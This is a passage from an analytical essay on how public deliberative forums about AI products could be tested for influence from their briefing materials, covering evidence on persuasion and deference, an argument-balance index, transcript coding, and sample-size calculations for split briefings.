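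| What happens if the fact turns out to be false | She moves back | She mostly stays | She waits to hear what the source says |
| What happens when she hears a good reply to the argument | She mostly stays | She moves some way back | She mostly stays |

A real participant is unlikely to fit just one column, and her stated reason is the weakest evidence in the table because people are good at finding arguments for conclusions they reached some other way. Someone who followed the panel can still repeat the briefing's best argument when surveyed about her reasons. Changing the named source or correcting a fact afterwards is a more reliable test because it compares what people do rather than the reasons they give.

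The evidence so far partly supports each explanation. According to Farrar and colleagues, Luskin and his co-authors found that the participants who knew most at the end had usually changed their views most, as the learning explanation predicts. But attentive participants pick up more facts and also hear more arguments, so the same pattern would appear if only the arguments mattered. The Tanzanian film is a stronger test because the people who also deliberated were chosen at random. Those who only watched the film learned as much as those who also deliberated but kept their opinions, so that kind of knowledge was not enough to change them.

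Goyal and colleagues found that better-justified statements went with larger shifts, which they take as a sign that people adopt well-reasoned arguments. They cite a similar result by Gerber and colleagues (2014) from thirteen small groups in Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll. Goyal and colleagues' measure supports a narrower claim, because they used a language model to judge whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", and a touching story could score as high as a careful argument. They also cite a Japanese study by Nakazawa and colleagues (2024), with 65 participants in eight groups, which found that personal experiences had a significant effect on opinions. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) offers a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applies it to a large randomised deliberation.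 Such a method can help show that group members influenced one another, but not whether they did so with good reasons.

Tanzania also provides the best evidence on deference. Sandefur and colleagues randomly assigned leaders to the small groups and asked the leaders for their policy views. Participants did not move towards their leader's views or their group's initial majority. They turned against cash payments, which the country's policy elites also opposed, but still wanted to spend the gas money quickly, which economists have long warned resource-rich countries against. If participants had simply copied the experts, they would probably have changed their views on both issues, provided the panel gave the usual advice about saving.

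That is evidence against blind deference, but not against selective deference. An earlier study of five small groups by Neblo (2007), which Goyal and colleagues also cite, found that influence followed respect rather than friendship or familiarity. Participants may respect someone because she argues well, or only because she sounds as if she would. The group leaders in Tanzania had instructions to keep their opinions to themselves, so participants had little to defer to. Experts on a panel, however, are there to give their opinions, and a briefing from Stanford has some authority before anyone reads it.

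The AI forums could easily have collected some of this evidence. American opposition to glasses that record automatically grew during the wearables forum, but none of the five questions on the knowledge test was about who can see a recording or how long a company keeps it. Analysts therefore can't check whether the people who turned against the glasses were those who had learned about them.

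## Testing a forum for briefing influence

An organiser or outside reviewer can check whether a briefing influenced a forum's results. After the event, she can compare the briefing's arguments with the changes in opinion and search the transcripts for the sources of participants' arguments. If she plans ahead, she can also randomly assign participants to different versions of the briefing. The numbers below are illustrative unless the text cites a source.

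### Scoring the arguments

The audit needs the final text of the briefing. Someone who won't do the scoring splits it into single arguments, including any background sentence that could sway a reader, then removes the "for" and "against" labels and shuffles the arguments.

At least three coders who haven't seen the forum's results then mark whether each argument supports the proposal, opposes it or does neither. They also score its strength and its specificity from 1 to 5. "Negative effects on some users" would get a 1 for specificity, and "a stranger could keep footage of your child for years" might get a 5. Adding the two scores gives each argument between 2 and 10 points. The reviewer averages the coders' points, totals them for each side, and calculates an index for each proposal:

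index = (pros − cons) ÷ (pros + cons)

The index is 1 if the briefing has only pros, −1 if it has only cons, and 0 if the two sides have equal point totals. Suppose the case for letting AI agents reorder groceries has three arguments worth 8, 7 and 6 points, and the case against has two worth 5 and 4. The index is then (21 − 9) ÷ 30 = 0.40. The table compares the index with the difference in differences for five invented proposals.

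| Invented proposal | Pros | Cons | Index | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may reorder groceries | 21 | 9 | 0.40 | +0.5 |
| Agents may book travel | 18 | 12 | 0.20 | −0.1 |
| Agents must keep a log of purchases | 14 | 14 | 0.00 | +0.2 |
| Agents may answer email | 10 | 15 | −0.20 | +0.1 |
| Agents may pay bills | 9 | 21 | −0.40 | −0.2 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.69, which looks high. But with only five proposals, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to differ from zero at the 5% level. Chang and colleagues published differences for 36 items, and for that number the threshold is much lower:

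r = t ÷ √(t² + n − 2) = 2.03 ÷ √(2.03² + 34) ≈ 0.33

Here n is the number of items and t is the value that results would exceed by chance, in either direction, 5% of the time. The formula treats the items as independent, although many of the 2023 proposals were variations on the same question. If the 36 items carried only as much information as 12 independent ones, the threshold would be 0.58.

The correlation could also miss the threshold even if a briefing is slanted, because both columns contain errors. Coders disagree even on simple judgments. Goyal and colleagues asked four graduate students whether each of 40 statements from a deliberation supported a proposal, opposed it or was neutral. All four agreed on only 37.5% of the statements. Strength is harder to judge than direction, so an audit needs several coders and should publish how often they agreed. A language model could be one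 of the coders. In 94% of comparisons in the same test, GPT-4o was at least as close to the other raters' average as the student it replaced.

The opinion changes are even less precise. The 36 differences in the US column of Chang and colleagues' table have a standard deviation of 0.28. The significance marks imply that chance alone would produce about 0.24, so most of the variation between items is probably noise. Averaging each item over the four countries would roughly halve that noise, provided the translations were equivalent.

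An outsider could start with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 deliberation on Colorado's AI act, since its briefing is online.

### Why a correlation would not prove slant

If the index and the opinion changes correlate at 0.5, the briefing may have pushed people towards the side it favoured. The correlation could also arise because that side had better arguments. A fair drafter would then have included strong points for that side, and participants would have found many of the same points persuasive when they heard them from each other.

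A reviewer can test this explanation with people who never saw the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues have published data on Americans who discussed the 2023 proposals with a chatbot. If the index predicts their opinion changes as well as it predicts the participants', the briefing's wording probably isn't the cause. If it predicts only the participants' changes, there is more reason to suspect that the briefing was slanted.

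Extreme first answers also tend to drift back towards the middle. Goyal and colleagues measured this drift by correlating people's first ratings with the later change in those ratings. The median correlation was −0.56 among the 2023 participants and −0.53 among the controls, who had no briefing. Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' removes only the drift that both groups share.

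The remaining drift could produce a misleading correlation if the drafters wrote extra cons for proposals they expected people to like. Those proposals would have a negative index, and some would also lose support only because they started too high. The reviewer should therefore add the initial gap between participants and controls to the calculation and check whether the index still predicts the changes.

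The index also doesn't detect arguments that the briefing leaves out. If a briefing on AI glasses never mentions bystanders, its pros and cons can still have equal totals. To find these gaps, the reviewer can ask a few supporters and opponents of each proposal to write down their five best arguments before they see the briefing. Coders then mark which of these arguments the briefing contains. If it contains nine of the supporters' ten arguments but only four of the opponents' ten, it omits more of the opponents' case, a problem that a correlation would not reveal.

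### Whose arguments do participants repeat?

For the transcript check, the reviewer numbers every argument in the briefing and adds any new ones the experts made in the plenaries. Coders then mark each statement in the small groups as matching the briefing, the experts, both or neither. The time of a statement helps coders identify its source, because a participant can't have taken an argument from an expert who hadn't yet spoken. Coders should also flag statements that follow a prompt from the discussion software, because the prompt may have suggested the argument.

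Many arguments are too obvious to trace to the briefing materials. Almost anyone might say that AI glasses threaten privacy, for example. The organisers can measure how common such arguments are by asking the control group for a one-sentence reason for each of a few ratings. If 30% of controls and 35% of participants mention privacy, the forum can account for only about five percentage points.

Unusual details are better evidence of a briefing's influence. If a briefing describes a widower who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning, and twenty groups mention a widower, they almost certainly got the example from the briefing. A factual error repeated from the briefing is even stronger evidence.

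Groups would probably repeat even a fair briefing more than a member's own experience, so heavy repetition isn't suspicious by itself. The abstract of *Information in Small Group Deliberation*, a field experiment, cites earlier research suggesting that group discussion promotes biased use of information. Part of that research concerns the "common knowledge effect", the tendency of groups to give more weight to information that many members already share, which in a deliberative poll is the briefing. The reviewer should therefore check whether groups repeat both sides equally. If the briefing has equal totals but participants repeat its pros three times as often as its cons, the coders may have overrated the cons, or participants may already have agreed with the pros.

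Organisers can make this check easier by having the software record which proposal is on the screen, so that coders can match each statement to a survey question. In the college deliberation that Goyal and colleagues analysed, 28.4% of participants, on average, said nothing about a given proposal. A transcript can't show what persuaded them, so organisers should ask for their reasons in the final survey.

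That deliberation produced 6,232 statements from 116 groups, or about 54 each. Goyal and colleagues count 792 small groups for the 2023 forum, where people joined up to four sessions. At the same rate, those groups would have made about 42,500 statements. The student raters took about a minute per statement, so one person would need roughly 700 hours to rate them all. A reviewer could have people code a random tenth and use a language model for the rest, after checking the model in all four languages.

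### Designing a split briefing

In a split briefing, the organisers randomly give participants different versions of the text. For example, one version of a briefing on AI glasses might include a paragraph about bystanders, while the other uses the same space for a second argument about data leaks. *Experimental methods*, a chapter on experiments with deliberating citizens, explains why a split briefing provides stronger evidence than an audit. If the groups are otherwise alike, researchers can attribute a difference between them to the change in the text.

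Assigning whole small groups to a briefing version is better than assigning individuals, because if half a group has read about bystanders, the other half will hear about them within minutes. Each group's video, chatbot and on-screen arguments also have to match its version. A shared plenary would mix the versions, because everyone would hear the experts answer a question about bystanders. The organisers can hold a separate plenary for each version with the same panel, or take the final ratings on the test proposals before the plenary.

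The Communication Initiative describes a small precedent in which four of eight focus groups on US Social Security reform received materials that framed the issue to persuade. Eight groups can reveal how people talk about an issue, but they are far too few to measure a half-point change in average ratings.

The number of participants needed depends on how much ratings vary. If each version has n readers and the ratings have variance σ², the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ² ÷ n). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

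n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² ÷ effect² = 15.68 × σ² ÷ effect²

With a standard deviation of 3 and an effect of 0.6 points, each version needs 15.68 × 9 ÷ 0.36 = 392 people. Adjusting for people's first ratings reduces this number, because those ratings partly predict the final ones. If the two ratings correlate at 0.6, the required number is multiplied by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which brings it down to 251.

People in small groups influence each other, and correcting for this increases the required sample size again. With groups of ten and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the sample size is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so each version needs 364 people.

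Published results suggest that the assumed standard deviation of 3 is about right. In the wearables forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports a change of 0.040 with a p value of 0.865 for glasses that ask permission before capturing. If the lab compared the two surveys as separate samples, that implies a standard deviation of about 3. The same calculation for other proposals gives values from 2 to 3.7.

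The correlation of 0.6 is too optimistic. Goyal and colleagues' figures on drift and on the spread of ratings imply about 0.44 for participants in 2023, and less in 2022. The groups of ten match Stanford CDDRL's description of the 2023 forum, but the intraclass correlation is still a guess. The organisers could calculate it from data they already have.

| Assumptions (standard deviation 3) | People per version, effect of 0.6 | People per version, effect of 0.3 |
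|---|---|---|
| No further adjustment | 392 | 1,568 |
| First and final ratings correlate at 0.6 | 251 | 1,004 |
| The same, in groups of ten | 364 | 1,456 |
| Correlation of 0.44, in groups of ten | 459 | 1,834 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. The 393 American participants in 2023 would have been enough for one version under the third set of assumptions but too few under the fourth. The 319 in 2025 would have been too few under both. If the participants had been split between two versions, the smallest effect that could have been reliably detected would have been about 0.9 points in 2023 and about 1.0 in 2025.

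Effects that large are unlikely. The largest American difference in differences in 2023 was 0.595, and that compared the whole forum with no forum. Changing one paragraph in the briefing would probably have a much smaller effect. A test pooling the four 2023 countries could have detected an effect of just under half a point, and a test in Meta's 2022 forum, with 6,342 participants, could have detected one of about a quarter of a point.

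A smaller forum can gain precision by varying the briefing for many proposals. Suppose the organisers pick twelve proposals and write two versions of each entry, one ending with the pros and one ending with the cons. Half the groups get the first version for six proposals and the second version for the other six, and the remaining groups get the reverse. If chance errors in a person's twelve ratings correlate at 0.1, averaging over the ratings multiplies the required number of people by (1 + 11 × 0.1) ÷ 12 = 0.175. Each half then needs about 321 people, instead of 1,834, to detect an average effect of 0.3. This would show whether having the last word matters on average, but not whether it changed the result for any one proposal.

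The organisers should publish the test proposals and the planned calculation beforehand. Otherwise they could test all 36 items and report the one or two that differ by chance.

### Is it fair to give people different briefings?

Participants give up a weekend because they expect good information and hope that their opinions will count. Giving some of them a briefing that the organisers know to be worse would betray both expectations and distort results that a company may use. A forum should therefore compare only versions that the advisory committee considers accurate and fair. Forums would still have plenty to test, because competent drafters disagree about order, examples and which arguments to leave out. Deliberately slanted versions should be tested in a separate study whose results no company will treat as public opinion.

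Before people agree to take part, the organisers should tell them that participants will receive somewhat different materials. After the final survey, the organisers should give everyone the other version and a chance to change their ratings, and report the revised ratings separately.

Farrar and colleagues avoided this kind of test in New Haven partly because fewer people would have received the best programme. That concern doesn't apply when two versions are equally defensible, because neither group gets a worse one. The organisers can combine the ratings if they agree. If they differ by 0.8 points, the organisers won't have a single result to report, but a company would be better off knowing that the public's answer depends on one paragraph of the briefing.

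A second version of the briefing also costs money, since someone has to write, review, translate and film it. Recruiting more people costs more. Chang and colleagues report that the organisers planned for 200 participants per country in 2023 and got almost twice as many. With the planned number, a split briefing in one country could have detected only effects of about 1.3 points or more.

### Cheaper tests

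The organisers could run the split as an online survey in which people rate the proposals, read one version of the briefing and rate them again. Without small groups, the sample size needs no adjustment for people influencing each other, so detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 1,265 readers per version. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online, so recruiting 2,530 readers is realistic. The survey would also be a safer place to try a slanted version, if the researchers tell readers about the slant afterwards. It can't show how a group discussion would strengthen or correct the slant.

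Another option is a briefing-only group, which gets the materials but no discussion or experts. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues provide a model in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023). In 2017 they randomly assigned constituents of two US senators to different ways of considering immigration reform. The analysis includes 198 people who discussed the issue in online text groups, 102 who worked through the same material alone, and 102 who received the material but could skip it. The software made the people working alone spend a minimum time on each screen.

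Compared with people who could skip the material, the discussion groups scored 9 percentage points higher on a measure of how much they felt they had changed their minds, and the people working alone scored 5 points higher. The survey only asked people after the session how much they had changed, so it doesn't show how far their policy ratings moved. A forum with surveys before and after could measure that directly.

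Organisers who copy this design have to decide whether to require reading. If reading is optional, the group resembles real participants at home, some of whom never open the briefing, while required reading shows how much the text could influence people who do read it. If there is only enough money for one group, optional reading is the better choice because it measures the briefing's influence as the forum used it.

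Uneven drop-out is a bigger problem. In the experiment by Minozzi and colleagues, people who worked alone could choose their own time, while those in discussion groups had to appear at a fixed hour. The two groups ended up differing in some respects, so the researchers weighted the answers to make them more alike on the characteristics they had measured. A forum could avoid much of this by asking everyone to keep two weekends free and assigning people to groups only when they log in on the first weekend. The briefing-only group would read the briefing and answer the survey that weekend, then join a full forum the next.

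The easiest test uses the briefing's chatbot, because the organisers only have to change its instructions. They could have it add the main opposing argument for half of the participants and answer only the question asked for the rest. But only 56.5% of the US participants in the wearables forum used the chatbot. An effect of 0.6 among users would average about 0.34 across all participants, so the test would need about three times as many people as it would if everyone used the chatbot.

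### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it would show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The index predicts participants' opinion changes but not those of people who never saw the briefing | Opinions moved in the direction the briefing favoured | Chance, if there are few independent proposals |
| Far more of one side's best arguments are missing from the briefing | Participants judged an incomplete case | Experts or other participants may have supplied the missing arguments |
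| Many groups repeat an unusual example or an error from the briefing | The text reached the discussion | People may have repeated it without changing their ratings |
| Participants repeat the briefing's pros far more often than its cons | One side's arguments had more influence on the discussion | Participants may already have agreed with that side, or the software may have prompted them |
| Two versions that reviewers considered fair produce different ratings | The result depends on drafting choices | Chance, if the organisers tested many proposals |
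| The briefing-only group's average moves as far as the full forum's | The briefing may account for most of the average change | Answering a second survey may have moved both groups, so compare them with the control group |
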